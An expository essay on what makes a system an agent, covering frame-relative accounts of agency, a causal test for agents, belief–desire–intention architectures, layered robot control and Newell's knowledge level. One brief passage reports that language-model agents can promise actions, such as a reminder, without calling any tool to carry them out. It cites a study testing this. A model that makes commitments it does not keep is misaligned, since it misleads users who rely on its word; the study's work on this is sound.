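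To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, we have to choose which causes to include in our model. A wall knocked over by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall, but a bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats. The causal test described below shows that choosing different variables can change what counts as the source.

Attributing goals requires a commitment to some principle for picking out the meaningful ones, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations. Without such a principle, we can describe anything as pursuing some goal, as Dennett did with the lectern. A rock could be described as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A well-known result about inferring rewards from behaviour illustrates the same problem, since any behaviour is optimal if every outcome is worth zero.

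Adaptation raises the same problem as Menace. If a policy gives different actions in different situations, we could say that it adapts, or that it never adapts, since it always gives the same action in the same situation. Abel and colleagues conclude that we have to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

They describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't precisely define a reference frame or formally prove that agency depends on one, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

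The four arguments are not equally convincing. Choosing a boundary may only be a way of saying which system we are asking about, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge. The weight we measure for a parcel depends on whether we include the cart, but that doesn't make weight relative. The argument about goals shows that behaviour alone doesn't determine a system's goal, but other evidence might, such as the route channels that researchers found inside the Sokoban network.

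Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which is a stronger claim than that we have to choose one. To show that it is arbitrary whether a system is an agent, they would need two equally acceptable frames, one in which the system is an agent and one in which it is not. A frame in which a rock pursues the goal of being a rock is possible, but hardly anyone would accept it. If no acceptable frame makes the rock an agent, and none makes a healthy adult human a non-agent, then the choice among acceptable frames makes no difference for these two, though it would matter in cases like Menace.

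### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find agents by experiment. The method looks for a policy that would change if actions had different effects, which is the feature that made both delivery carts count as functional agents. It requires a causal model with two kinds of variable. For example, a mouse might be able to step left or right on an icy floor, with cheese on one side. The ordinary variables are the direction of its step, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which sets how it depends on the others. In the same order, the mechanism variables are the mouse's policy, how slippery the floor is, and which side the cheese is usually on.

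The test then goes roughly as follows:

1. Change one mechanism while keeping the others fixed, and see whether the mouse's policy responds. For example, move the cheese to the other side and let the mouse learn. Its policy changes, as it also would if the floor became so slippery that it usually slid the opposite way.
2. For each response, check whether it would remain if the variable in question had no further effects. The mouse still responds to where the cheese is, even if nothing else depends on getting it. It responds to the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so that response disappears.
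3. If a mechanism shows a response that remains, classify its variable as a decision, and classify the variable it responds to as a utility, meaning something the agent values for itself.
4. Assign decisions and utilities that are linked in this way to the same agent.

The mouse's step is therefore a decision, and getting the cheese is its utility. A rock's roll across the ice would not be a decision, because the rock would roll the same way if someone moved the cheese.

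Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to a common reinforcement learning design with an *actor* and a *critic*. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. After each action, the critic compares its estimate with the reward that followed and corrects itself.

Suppose the model includes the critic's estimates, the rating of the chosen action, and the critic's error. If we change how the ratings work, the actor's policy changes. If we change the rewards but hold the critic fixed, the actor's policy stays the same, because the actor responds only to the ratings. The critic responds to the rewards, but only because they affect its error. By this test, there are therefore two agents, an actor that pursues high ratings and a critic that pursues accurate estimates.

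The model could instead include only the action, its effect on the world, and the reward. If we change which outcomes bring reward, the system learns to act differently, so the test finds one agent, and its utility is the reward. The software is the same in both cases, but the number of agents and what they value depend on which variables the researcher includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage that Abel and colleagues quote, that their results are relative to a frame, meaning a choice of variables.

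*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out the further problem that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes something a mechanism variable. The same causal model can be written with or without such variables, and in an example with the same structure as the mouse, the test finds an agent in only one version. The result for Menace also depends on how we write the model. Suppose we change the rules so that three in a row loses. After enough games, the bead counts will be very different. If we treat the beads as the mechanism behind Menace's moves, its policy has adapted, and the test finds an agent. If we treat them as ordinary variables, the mechanism is "draw a bead at random", which hasn't changed, and the test finds no agent.

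This is therefore the same choice between "state" and "rule", described in different terms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids the choice with a definition that needs only ordinary variables. The paper also describes the test as theoretical rather than practical. One can change the rules for a matchbox machine and let it learn again, but doing this for every mechanism that might influence a large AI system would be much harder.

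### Relative, but perhaps still objective

Velocity suggests that agency need not be only in the eye of the beholder, even if it is relative to a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. Neither is her real velocity, yet nobody thinks her motion is an illusion.

The frames for velocity are on an equal footing in a way that the levels of description for Menace are not. One reason is that we can convert between the frames in either direction, by adding or subtracting the speed of the train, but we can convert between the levels in only one. Someone who knows the beads and the rules can work out the chance of each move, but someone who knows only the chances can't work out the number of beads, since two out of four gives the same chance as four out of eight.

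People in different frames also agree about many other facts, such as whether the passenger walks into a door. Similarly, if three in a row lost the game, Menace would in time play differently, whether its boxes are open or closed and whether we call the beads part of its rule or part of its state. So at least in this case, the classification depends on the frame, but the fact that makes us want to call Menace an agent doesn't. A realist such as List could say that the capacity to adapt is real and that we just haven't decided how much of it agency requires.

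But physics also has a theory of which frames are equally good, at least for uniform motion, and there is no comparable theory for agency. Abel and colleagues leave this question to future work. Floridi and Sanders offer standards for comparing levels, but they don't think any level reveals what a system is in itself. They say we understand systems only through our models of them, and can ask only that a model be coherent and fit for its purpose. The comparison with velocity would allow a more realist view of agency than theirs.

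### Finding the level in the system itself

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, suggest that some systems select their own level of description. Physicists *coarse-grain* when they summarise fine detail in a few large-scale variables, as when they replace the motions of countless molecules with a single temperature. Horibe and Suzuki argue that a system can do this to itself, compressing its own detail into a few variables that then constrain what its parts do next. They call this constraint downward causation, but they don't mean that it involves any new physical force.

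One of their examples is the bacterium *E. coli*. A rise in temperature often means that oxygen is about to run out, and the bacterium responds to the warmth by turning down its genes for respiration in advance. If the usual relation between temperature and oxygen is reversed for long enough, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response. Horibe and Suzuki infer that the link is part of how the bacterium is organised, not just a pattern an observer reads into it. They call any difference between what the system anticipates and what happens the *internal gap*, and they think living systems use it to correct themselves.

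Menace has something like the first part of this. Its beads summarise all the games it has played, and they constrain its next move whether or not anyone counts them. But it doesn't anticipate anything, and Michie chose its objective. Horibe and Suzuki accept that artificial neural networks can also compress their inputs into variables of their own, but they distinguish these networks from organisms because the networks' objectives come from outside. Like Figà-Talamanca, they treat the origin of a system's goals as relevant to its agency.

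Horibe and Suzuki's criterion still depends partly on observers, however, because it includes an *external gap*, the difference between how a system works and how an observer models it. A biologist who built a better model of *E. coli* would narrow this gap without changing the bacterium. The internal part of the criterion is more promising. Researchers still have to find out which variables a system uses, but they can do so by experiment. For example, adding three beads to one of Menace's boxes changes how it plays, but painting the box a different colour doesn't.

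## Software built on a theory of intention

People built the chess computer and the learning matchboxes first, and then asked whether these machines were agents. In the late 1980s, some AI researchers started instead with a philosopher's theory of intention and designed programs to fit it.

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention isn't a kind of desire. Someone can want to go to a concert this evening and also want to finish a report, even if she can't do both. But once she intends to go to the concert, it would be irrational to intend to spend the whole evening on the report as well. The intention also settles how she'll spend the evening, so she stops weighing her options and starts working out how to get to the hall. If a friend suggests dinner at eight, she can turn it down without comparing dinner with the concert.

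Bratman thought people need intentions because thinking takes time. A being with unlimited computing power could work out the best action at every moment, but people can't, so they decide some things in advance and let those decisions limit what they consider later. Their plans are also partial, as when someone decides to buy a book but leaves open which shop to visit and how to pay.

Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, notes that some philosophers think intentions are made up of beliefs and desires. He replies that this hardly matters to someone designing an agent, because if intentions and mere desires do different jobs, that is reason enough to give intentions their own component. His reply suggests that these philosophers' dispute with Bratman is partly about what implements an intention, though it doesn't refute them. An account of what intentions do can leave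 the question of implementation open.

### From the theory to an architecture

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned the theory into a design for a program. The program stores beliefs, desires, a library of recipes for getting things done, and the intentions the agent has adopted, arranged into plans. A means-end reasoner generates ways to carry out unfinished plans, and an opportunity analyser generates options when the world changes. A filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, and a deliberation process chooses among the rest. The paper only specified this design. According to *Planning Agents*, the first working system with this belief–desire–intention (BDI) architecture was PRS, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987.

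Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, argued for the same three components without relying on human psychology. Their example was OASIS, an air traffic management system being tested at Sydney airport. OASIS gets wind readings from only some aircraft at some times, so it has to store what it has learned, which they call its beliefs. Its desires are its objectives, such as landing one plane at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and making the most of the runway, and it may not be able to achieve them all.

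Rao and Georgeff call a system's stored choice of what to do its intentions. The system needs them because conditions can change while it is choosing and while it is acting. If it followed decision theory, it would choose again after every change, which takes time and risks further changes in the meantime. A conventional program would run to the end whatever happened. To do something in between, the system has to store its current choice and limit how often it reconsiders.

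### One turn of the loop

Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the cycle that such programs typically run. Suppose a delivery cart has one parcel due at Mill Lane by noon and another due at Hill Road by three. It intends to reach Mill Lane by noon, using the bridge. With Bratman and colleagues' filter included, one turn of the cycle might go like this:

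1. **Sense.** A traffic message reports that the bridge has closed.
2. **Revise beliefs.** The cart replaces "the bridge is open" with "the bridge is closed", so that its beliefs remain consistent.
3. **Generate options.** The means-end reasoner proposes the tunnel and the ring road as other ways to Mill Lane. The opportunity analyser proposes going to Hill Road first, because the cart is already close to it.
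4. **Filter.** Going to Hill Road first would make the cart late for Mill Lane, so the filter discards that option.
5. **Deliberate.** The cart compares the tunnel with the ring road and adopts the intention to use the tunnel.
6. **Act.** It looks up the steps for driving through the tunnel, carries out the first one and returns to step 1.

The cart gave up its route but kept its intention to reach Mill Lane by noon, and that intention determined which options it compared in step 5.

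An agent that could never reopen a decision would do badly, so Bratman and colleagues added a *filter override*, a list of conditions under which a discarded option is considered anyway. If the Hill Road parcel contained urgent medicine, for example, the override might send that option on to deliberation, though the cart could still decide to go to Mill Lane first.

Rao and Georgeff distinguish agents by what makes them drop an intention. A *blindly committed* cart rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its intention, so it would ignore the message about the bridge. A *single-minded* cart accepts new beliefs and would drop the intention if, for instance, it learned that every route was closed. An *open-minded* cart also lets its desires change, so it would drop the intention if it no longer wanted to deliver that parcel.

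### How often to reconsider

Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when it reconsiders a plan because of a conflicting option, and *bold* when it carries on with the plan. They illustrate the difference with Rosie, a robot that has to fix a computer display and brings a new picture tube, expecting to replace the old one.

| What Rosie finds | Reconsiders? | Was that the better choice? |
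|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Yes | Yes, because turning it up is far cheaper |
| The old tube could be repaired | Yes | No, because repair is only slightly better and the comparison took time |
| The old tube could be repaired but would soon fail again | Yes | No, because Rosie replaces it anyway |
| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | No | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | No | No |
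| A spare tube, slightly better but slow to compare | No | Yes |

In the last row, Rosie uses the worse tube but still does the right thing, because finding out which tube was better would have taken more effort than the improvement was worth.

No override could get every case right. If it flagged an option only when switching was worthwhile, the agent could switch whenever it flagged one and would have no need to deliberate. Cariani adds that the override has to take much less computation than deliberation, or there would be no point in having it. It therefore has to be approximate, and adjusting it so that the agent is less likely to waste time on bad options makes the agent more likely to miss good ones. Bratman and colleagues did not specify what should trigger it.

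In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested when an agent should reconsider its plans, using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent scores points by filling holes. *Introducing the Tileworld* had proposed that the best strategy for reconsidering would depend largely on the environment. Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which finished each plan before making another, with cautious ones, which reconsidered at every opportunity. When the world changed slowly, the bold agents did better, because the cautious ones spent time replanning instead of moving. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents could do better, because they noticed sooner that a plan had become pointless.

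Suppose each of the cart's trips takes ten minutes, and customers who cancel do so halfway through on average. A bold cart then wastes the remaining five minutes of each cancelled trip. A cautious cart checks once a minute for six seconds, so it spends about a minute per trip on checking.

| Share of trips cancelled | Bold cart: minutes wasted per trip | Cautious cart: minutes wasted per trip |
|---|---|---|
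| 1 in 20 | 0.25 | about 1 |
| 1 in 5 | 1 | about 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 2.5 | about 1 |

If each check took thirty seconds instead, checking throughout a trip would take five minutes, and the bold cart would do better at all three rates. So how often a cart should reconsider depends on its processor's speed as well as its customers' habits.

A cart that was notified of each cancellation immediately could do better than either, because it would need to reconsider only then. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) applies a version of this idea to an agent that uses a language model to work with a partner. The agent replans when its partner's behaviour contradicts what it believed about the partner. In one setting, it replanned 2.0 times per episode and earned a reward of 1,533. With three more general triggers, it replanned 43, 169 and 119 times per episode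 and earned 1,490, 1,510 and 1,480 respectively. Some of these triggers led to higher rewards in other settings, but none did so consistently.

### Intentions, or a list with that name?

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that the cart intends anything. Its programmers called one of its lists "intentions", but they could have called it anything. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist McDermott (1976) criticised colleagues who name the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assume what they need to show. He suggested that they call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implements part of understanding. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage.

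The warning seems to apply to Rao and Georgeff, who allow a system's beliefs to be a variable, a database or "some other data structure". But they identify beliefs by their function, which is to keep information about the world up to date for choosing actions. If we rename the cart's list of intentions G0034, the cart still looks for ways to carry out whatever is on the list, discards options that conflict with it, and keeps each item there until some condition removes it. Someone who knew Bratman's theory but not the original label could work out which list held the intentions.

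Now suppose we restore the name and cut the connections, so that the cart writes to the list but never reads it. The list is correctly named but no longer affects what the cart does. Like an accurate probe of the Sokoban network, it may record what the cart will do without helping to cause it.

Passing the G0034 test shows that the list has the role Bratman gave to intentions in reasoning. A functionalist would count the list as an intention, at least of a simple kind, because on that view the role is all there is to intending. Someone else might think that an intention's contents must mean something to the cart itself. That person would want to know what makes a string of characters on the list stand for Mill Lane, which the architecture doesn't explain.

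One could also define commitment by behaviour, much as Dennett defines belief. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calculates an "intention quotient" for an agent and counts the agent as committed to a goal if the quotient stays high until the agent believes it has reached the goal or can't reach it. A lookup table that copied the cart exactly would presumably get the same result without comparing or discarding any options. For Bratman, the table would have no intentions, because he defines them partly by how they affect reasoning. His account is a dependence view about inner organisation, but it doesn't specify the material.

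Software built around language models makes McDermott's warning relevant again. Many such systems have a field that records the current task. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) argues that this isn't a commitment in the BDI sense unless the software also records why the task is still active and which events would allow the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it. Promises made in conversation raise a similar problem, because a model can write "I'll remind you tomorrow" without setting a reminder. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tests whether an agent that makes a promise also calls a tool that could enable it to keep the promise.

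### Logics that did not describe any program

Other researchers tried to make the theory precise with logic. Rao and Georgeff's version uses *possible worlds*, each a branching tree of ways events could go. An agent believes something if it is true in every world compatible with the agent's beliefs. Desires and intentions have their own sets of worlds.

In these logics, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If the cart believed that its map was correct, it would also believe that a particular route was the shortest, because the map implies it. A real cart has to run a planner to find that out. Similarly, a cart that intends to deliver the parcel also intends that either the parcel arrives or the town hall burns down, because the first implies the second. The systems Rao and Georgeff favour do avoid a related mistake, since a cart can believe that the trip will wear down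 its tyres without intending to wear them down.

Rao and Georgeff admitted that there had been "little or no connection" between work on the theory and work on the programs. Michael Wooldridge criticized this gap more generally. In an abstract listed by Sciweavers, he calls for *computationally grounded* theories of agency, ones we can interpret in terms of a concrete model of computation. Suppose we prove that every agent obeying the logic drops impossible intentions. Without this grounding, we can't apply the proof to a particular cart, because nobody has said which of the cart's states count as intending something.

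Researchers have tried to close the gap between theory and software by starting from the program. Su et al. (2005), in *Computationally Grounded Model of BDI-Agents*, base an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions on its observations, which they identify with its local states. Alechina and Logan, in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, prefer logics in which beliefs are particular sentences, so that a cart with a map needn't already believe every fact about routes that the map implies. Leask, in *GROVE*, defines how intentions are revised in terms of constraints and preferences on how an agent's own plans could play out.

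This was a problem with the specification, and the carts would have worked just as well without the logic. But it shows that even with a precise account of what intentions are, we may be unable to determine whether a given machine has any. We also need an account of which machine states would count as intentions.

### The architecture with language models

Recent systems have put language models into the old cycle. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes one called NatBDI, which stores beliefs as ordinary sentences. Its developers write the plans in a restricted form of English, and a language model judges whether the conditions for using a plan follow from the current beliefs. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) similarly recommends letting the model suggest beliefs and draft plans, but having the surrounding software decide by explicit rules which to adopt and when to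 revise them.

Many developers leave these components out and let the model handle everything. Agiollo and Omicini call this trend *eliminativism*, the idea that higher-level notions such as belief and intention become unnecessary once we understand the lower level. They think it is a mistake because engineers need those notions to design agents well. Their claim is about usefulness, so a developer could accept it without thinking that the models believe anything.

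Designers who leave out the intention component still have to decide how far an agent should commit to a plan. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models look for a coin in buildings whose layout they couldn't see. Under a conservative strategy, the models planned only with what they had observed. Under an aggressive one, they guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin and replanned after a failure. Both strategies solved similar numbers of problems. With reliable statistics about the layout, the aggressive strategy needed around 40% fewer calls to the model than the conservative one, which received no statistics. Without the statistics, it saved few calls and led to far more failed moves. The conservative strategy was usually safer, but the aggressive one failed less often in a set of household tasks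 when the models described the problem for a separate planning program instead of writing the plan themselves. The models also treated "83% of the time" almost as if it meant "always", which would be risky if the statistics were wrong.

Knowing when to give up is harder for these systems. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 planning tasks, ten of which were impossible. The models recognised that a task was impossible in fewer than 10% of their attempts at those ten. Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent is supposed to drop an intention it can't fulfil, but that rule is of little use to an agent that can't tell which intentions are impossible. One of the four models was the old Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the figure may not hold for the strongest current models.

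### What building the agents added to the theory

Bratman's 1987 theory requires intentions to be reasonably stable but doesn't specify how stable. A programmer implementing it has to choose a rule for when the agent reconsiders its intentions, even if the rule is "never". Tests of different rules showed that the best one depends on how fast the world changes and how long deliberation takes.

If the cart compared all its options afresh at every junction, regardless of its earlier choice, that choice would settle nothing, and on Bratman's account it would hardly be an intention. Some resistance to reconsideration is therefore part of what an intention is, though the right amount depends on the agent and its surroundings. In a later paper on the stability of intention, Bratman defended one approach to reconsideration for "planning agents like us" and conjectured that a more thoroughly consequentialist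 one might suit designers of artificial planners.

Cheap computing puts more pressure on the theory. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, models the choice between repairing a damaged plan and making a new one. In simplified form,

advantage of repair = (cost of replanning − cost of repair) − loss of quality + cost to others avoided

If replanning takes no time or computation, the bracket can't be positive, and the loss of quality is a further reason not to repair. The only remaining reason to keep the old plan is that other people or agents are relying on it; for instance, the cart's customers may have arranged to be at home. Replanning still takes time and computation, and *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) lists when a robot should replan as an open problem.

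Bratman's original reason for having intentions would not apply to an agent with unlimited computing power. Such an agent might still need to keep its word, but it wouldn't need to limit how often it reconsiders its plans. The usefulness of intentions therefore depends on how much an agent can compute in the time available, which is a fact about its implementation. It doesn't depend on what the agent is made of, since a brain and a slow chip are both limited in this way.

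## Robots built in layers

BDI programs save time by deliberating less often. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already designed a robot that could get around a cluttered laboratory with hardly any deliberation.

Most mobile robots at the time turned sensor readings into a model of their surroundings, used the model to plan a route, and then carried out the plan. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was ready. If one step went wrong, the robot might carry out the rest in the wrong place. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) calls one result "running researcher syndrome", in which somebody has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

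### Avoid, wander, explore

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the problem by what an onlooker would see the robot doing. He listed eight "levels of competence", starting with these:

0. Avoid contact with objects.
1. Wander around without hitting things.
2. Explore, by heading for distant places that look reachable.

The other five levels range from making maps to reasoning about how objects behave. Each level includes the earlier ones. For example, a robot that wanders without hitting things is also avoiding contact.

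To reach each level, Brooks added a layer of control made of small programs, called modules, that send each other messages. No module controls the others, and they share no memory. He debugged layer 0 thoroughly and then left it alone. Layer 1 can read data from inside layer 0 and replace some of its messages, which Brooks calls *suppression*. Layer 0 keeps running, and if layer 1 sends no message in time, the robot acts on layer 0's messages.

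Suppose the robot has picked a distant corner to explore, and someone puts a box in the way. All three layers are running at once:

- In layer 2, a path planner keeps sending out the direction of the corner. Its messages suppress the random headings that layer 1 would otherwise use for wandering.
- Layer 0 treats every point that the sonar detects as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance.
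- Layer 1 combines this force with the direction of the corner, and the result points past the box.
- If the box is dead ahead, another module in layer 0 stops the robot.

The robot goes around the box because a pull toward the corner and a push away from the box add up to a detour, although no module works out that route. The planner then uses a record of how far the robot has moved to correct its direction.

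Brooks had finished only layers 0 and 1 and part of layer 2. With layer 0 alone, the robot stayed in an open space until something approached, and two people could herd it through doorways. With layer 2 added, the robot turned aside when people walked in front of it but still reached the place it had chosen. Sometimes a faulty sonar reading led it to choose a destination on the far side of a wall. The pull toward the destination and the push away from the wall then nearly cancelled, and the robot stood still until a module in layer 2 detected that it was idle and started a search for another destination.

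### Passing a problem upwards

Robots of this kind were fast but hard to extend. The most ambitious was Herbert, programmed to find and fetch drink cans in an office. Gat knows of no record that it ever completed the whole task without a mistake. He also quotes Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who complained in 1991 that upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom can mean redesigning the whole controller. They also found that a low layer should sometimes override a higher one.

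Around 1990, at least three groups arrived more or less independently at a different design with three components. The *controller* connects sensors to motors and stores almost nothing. The *sequencer* chooses which behaviour the controller should run and remembers what has happened so far. The *deliberator* does slow work such as planning, which involves predictions about the future. Gat thinks the design has three components because they differ in this way in what they store.

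Alfred, a cylindrical robot about a foot wide that entered a contest in 1993, used this design. The controller turned the robot away from a box ahead on its left or right. If the box was straight ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing a side, so it slowed the robot, stopped it when it got close, and left the choice to the sequencer. If Alfred was wandering, it then turned from side to side through wider and wider angles until it could move forward again. If it was trying to leave a room with three possible exits, the sequencer allowed a limited time for each exit before trying the next. The deliberator searched a map for paths through a maze, so if a box had blocked a corridor there, the deliberator would have had to find another route.

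Alfred was the only robot to complete the maze event, and one person wrote all its contest code in three days. Gat calls the deliberator "trivial and uninteresting", which he means as praise for the rest of the design.

Some recent robots divide the work between two neural networks. Helix, which the robotics company Figure announced in February 2025, controls the upper body of a humanoid robot. A large vision-language model interprets the scene and the instructions, and updates its output 7 to 9 times a second. A much smaller network turns that output and the current camera images into movements 200 times a second, so it issues between 22 and 29 commands between the large model's updates. If someone puts a mug between the robot's hand and the packet it is reaching for, a very quick swerve has to come from the small network. That network has no hand-written module for avoiding things, so whether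 it swerves depends on what it learned in training.

Figure calls the large model System 2 and the small one System 1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of human thinking. *Hierarchical Control* describes Kahneman's System 1 as fast, automatic and closed to introspection, and his System 2 as slow and based on reasoning.

In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, Sloman (2002) proposes an architecture for adult human minds with a layer that neither Alfred nor Helix has. *Reactive* mechanisms respond automatically to triggers. *Deliberative* mechanisms consider the possible results of different actions. *Meta-management* monitors and evaluates these other processes and can partly redirect them. An alarm system, which matches patterns instead of reasoning, can interrupt everything else. It sometimes makes mistakes because it has to be quick.

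If a robot had this architecture, the alarm might stop it before any other part had identified the box. The deliberative layer would then compare going around the box with taking another corridor. If that corridor were also blocked and the robot kept switching its plan between the two, meta-management could detect the loop and change how the robot plans. The module that got Brooks's robot away from the wall was simpler and checked only whether the robot was moving.

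### A layer is a part of the robot

All of these layers are components. Brooks's robot will still wander if engineers switch off its top layer, and they can record the messages that pass between layers. Levels of description, such as Marr's, each describe the whole robot. The robot's modules can't compete with the circuits that run them for control of the wheels, as two layers can, because the modules and the circuits are the same machine described in two ways.

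Brooks distinguished levels of competence, which describe what the whole robot does, from layers of control, which are the parts he added to make the robot do it. Avoiding contact is the level 0 competence, but the module called Avoid belongs to layer 1. Layer 0 avoids contact without that module, by halting or running away.

*Parts and wholes* makes a similar distinction more generally. It distinguishes the relation between a whole and one of its parts from realisation, which holds between the whole and all of its parts, organised as they are. The whole can therefore behave differently even when one part contributes the same thing. For example, Brooks's path planner sends out the direction of the corner whether or not a box is in the way, but the robot takes a different path when there is one.

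The robot looked like an agent because it seemed to be trying to reach the corner without hitting anything. No single layer does that, because the path planner receives no information about the box and layer 0 receives none about the corner. This is a reason not to treat the top layer as the agent and the rest of the robot as its vehicle, even though the path planner has the destination and the lower layers only keep the robot from hitting things.

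The top layer isn't always in command. In ATLANTIS, Gat's version of the three-layer design, the sequencer controls the planner. Sloman also says that higher layers need not dominate. In grief, for example, unwanted thoughts keep drawing attention away from what the person is trying to think about, and meta-management partly loses control. Brooks went further and suggested viewing his control system as many agents, "each busy with their own solipsist world".

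Faster hardware raises another problem for identifying the agent with the top layer. Gat points out that "slow" means slow compared with changes in the surroundings. If a planner were fast enough, the controller could contain it and a separate deliberator would be unnecessary, though he adds that nobody has built one that fast for realistic environments. If the deliberator were the agent, a faster processor could remove the agent without changing how the robot behaves.

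We can still ask whether the planner alone is an agent, but being at the top of a stack doesn't settle that.

### A level with only goals, knowledge and actions

In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) gives an account of levels that do describe a whole machine. He adds one level above those that computer engineers already used. The table leaves out a level for the machine's overall layout, which he placed beside the others.

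| Level | What the machine processes at this level |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowledge |
| Symbol, or program | Symbols and expressions |
| Logic | Bits |
| Circuit | Current and voltage |
| Device | Electrons and magnetic domains |

Each level has its own laws, so a programmer needn't know about voltages. Engineers can define a level by those laws or in terms of the level below it. Newell thinks both definitions have to exist and agree, and that neither is more fundamental.

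At the knowledge level, the whole system is an agent. It has a set of goals, some knowledge, and a body that can perform certain actions. Its behaviour follows the *principle of rationality*: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. The description leaves out the system's parts and how it stores what it knows. If a robot's goal is to reach the corner and it knows there is room to the left of the box, we can predict that it will go left. We would make the same prediction about Alfred or a person with that goal and knowledge.

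Newell adds further principles for cases where several actions would work. If more than one action leads to a goal, the agent selects all of them, and if it has two goals, it keeps the actions that serve both. Suppose that going left or right would get the robot to the corner, and that going right or waiting would keep it off a wet patch of floor. Then

{left, right} ∩ {right, wait} = {right}

and the robot goes right. If the floor were wet on both sides, the second set would contain only waiting. The sets would have nothing in common, and these principles would not tell us what the robot will do. One can add preferences and probabilities, but Newell concludes that no principle of this kind determines everything an agent does in the real world.

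He therefore calls the knowledge level an approximation. Brooks's robot is an example of where it fails. The robot stood still because two forces nearly cancelled, although we might expect an agent that wants to get past a wall to look for a door. We need a description of the robot's modules to explain why it didn't move.

Describing a system at the knowledge level is much like taking Dennett's intentional stance towards it, but Newell insists that his levels belong to the machine and aren't only a point of view. Many electronic circuits have no description at the logic level, because voltages can work as bits only in special kinds of circuit. Engineers also can't add levels in between whenever they like, because a level exists only if there is a routine way to build systems to a specification written at that level. Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction are much easier to define, because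 an observer only has to choose what to observe.

### Roles all the way down

The best argument for the continuum view is Lycan's claim that "role" and "occupant" are relative terms. His example, which Johnson discusses, is an imaginary device that recognises faces. It consists of a locator that identifies the angle of view, an analyser that codes the features, a librarian that compares the code with stored ones, and a public relations officer that gets the right name spoken.

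The analyser occupies one of the roles involved in recognising a face. "Analyser" also names a role, which a projector and a scanner might occupy together. "Scanner" names a role too, which a light meter could occupy if it had some way of reporting a 0 or a 1. The light meter depends on chemicals that react to light. Each thing in the series is an occupant relative to the level above it and a role relative to the level below.

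So anyone who calls the role the nature of face recognition, and everything beneath it implementation, has chosen one step in a series of similar steps. Lycan adds that purpose is a matter of degree. It is more natural to say what the librarian is for than what the chemicals are for, and he finds no point at which purposes suddenly stop.

Johnson objects that Lycan has combined two different series. Atoms make up molecules and molecules make up cells, so an atom, a molecule and a cell are three different things. But a gene and a carrier of hereditary information are the same segment of DNA under different descriptions, so nobody could take the carrier apart and find a gene inside. Johnson thinks psychological capacities are related to the brain in this second way. Psychologists can divide the task of recognising a face into smaller tasks, but more division won't turn a task into neurons.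 At some point they have to take a different kind of step and identify which neurons carry out the task.

This is the same confusion as the one between layers and levels. It damages Lycan's picture of a single ladder from minds down to molecules, but his point about relative terms still holds within each series. In Newell's series, which contains only descriptions of whole machines, the symbol level implements the knowledge level, and the logic level implements the symbol level. The point applies even though Newell's levels are few and distinct, because each is still above one and below another.

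Agency could still have a level of its own. "Hotter" and "colder" are relative terms, but water freezes at a definite temperature. Similarly, goals could appear in the description at one level but not at the levels below it, even though every level implements the one above. Someone could accept all of Lycan's claims about roles and occupants and still hold a separability view, on which an agent is anything with a true description at the knowledge level, however the lower levels make it true.

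To rule this out, someone who holds the continuum view would need to show that agency itself gradually decreases from one level to the next. Lycan's claim about degrees of purpose offers some support, but his example is about smaller and smaller parts. The whole face recogniser is no less purposeful because a light meter has hardly any purpose.

### Concepts that need an architecture

Sloman wouldn't define agency at Newell's level. He rejects the requirement of rationality, because much of what goes on in a mind is reaction, which is neither rational nor irrational. He also thinks our concepts of mind depend on the architecture that produces the behaviour. If a computer has no file manager, it makes no sense to ask how efficiently it defragments its files.

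Sloman argues that different emotions also require different layers. Many kinds of fear need only reactive mechanisms. Apprehension needs a deliberative layer, because it involves thinking about what might happen. Grief and humiliation need meta-management, because they disrupt a person's control of their own thoughts. If insects have only the reactive layer, a flea can't be apprehensive, and its awareness of the chimpanzee it is biting is very different from the chimpanzee's awareness of it.

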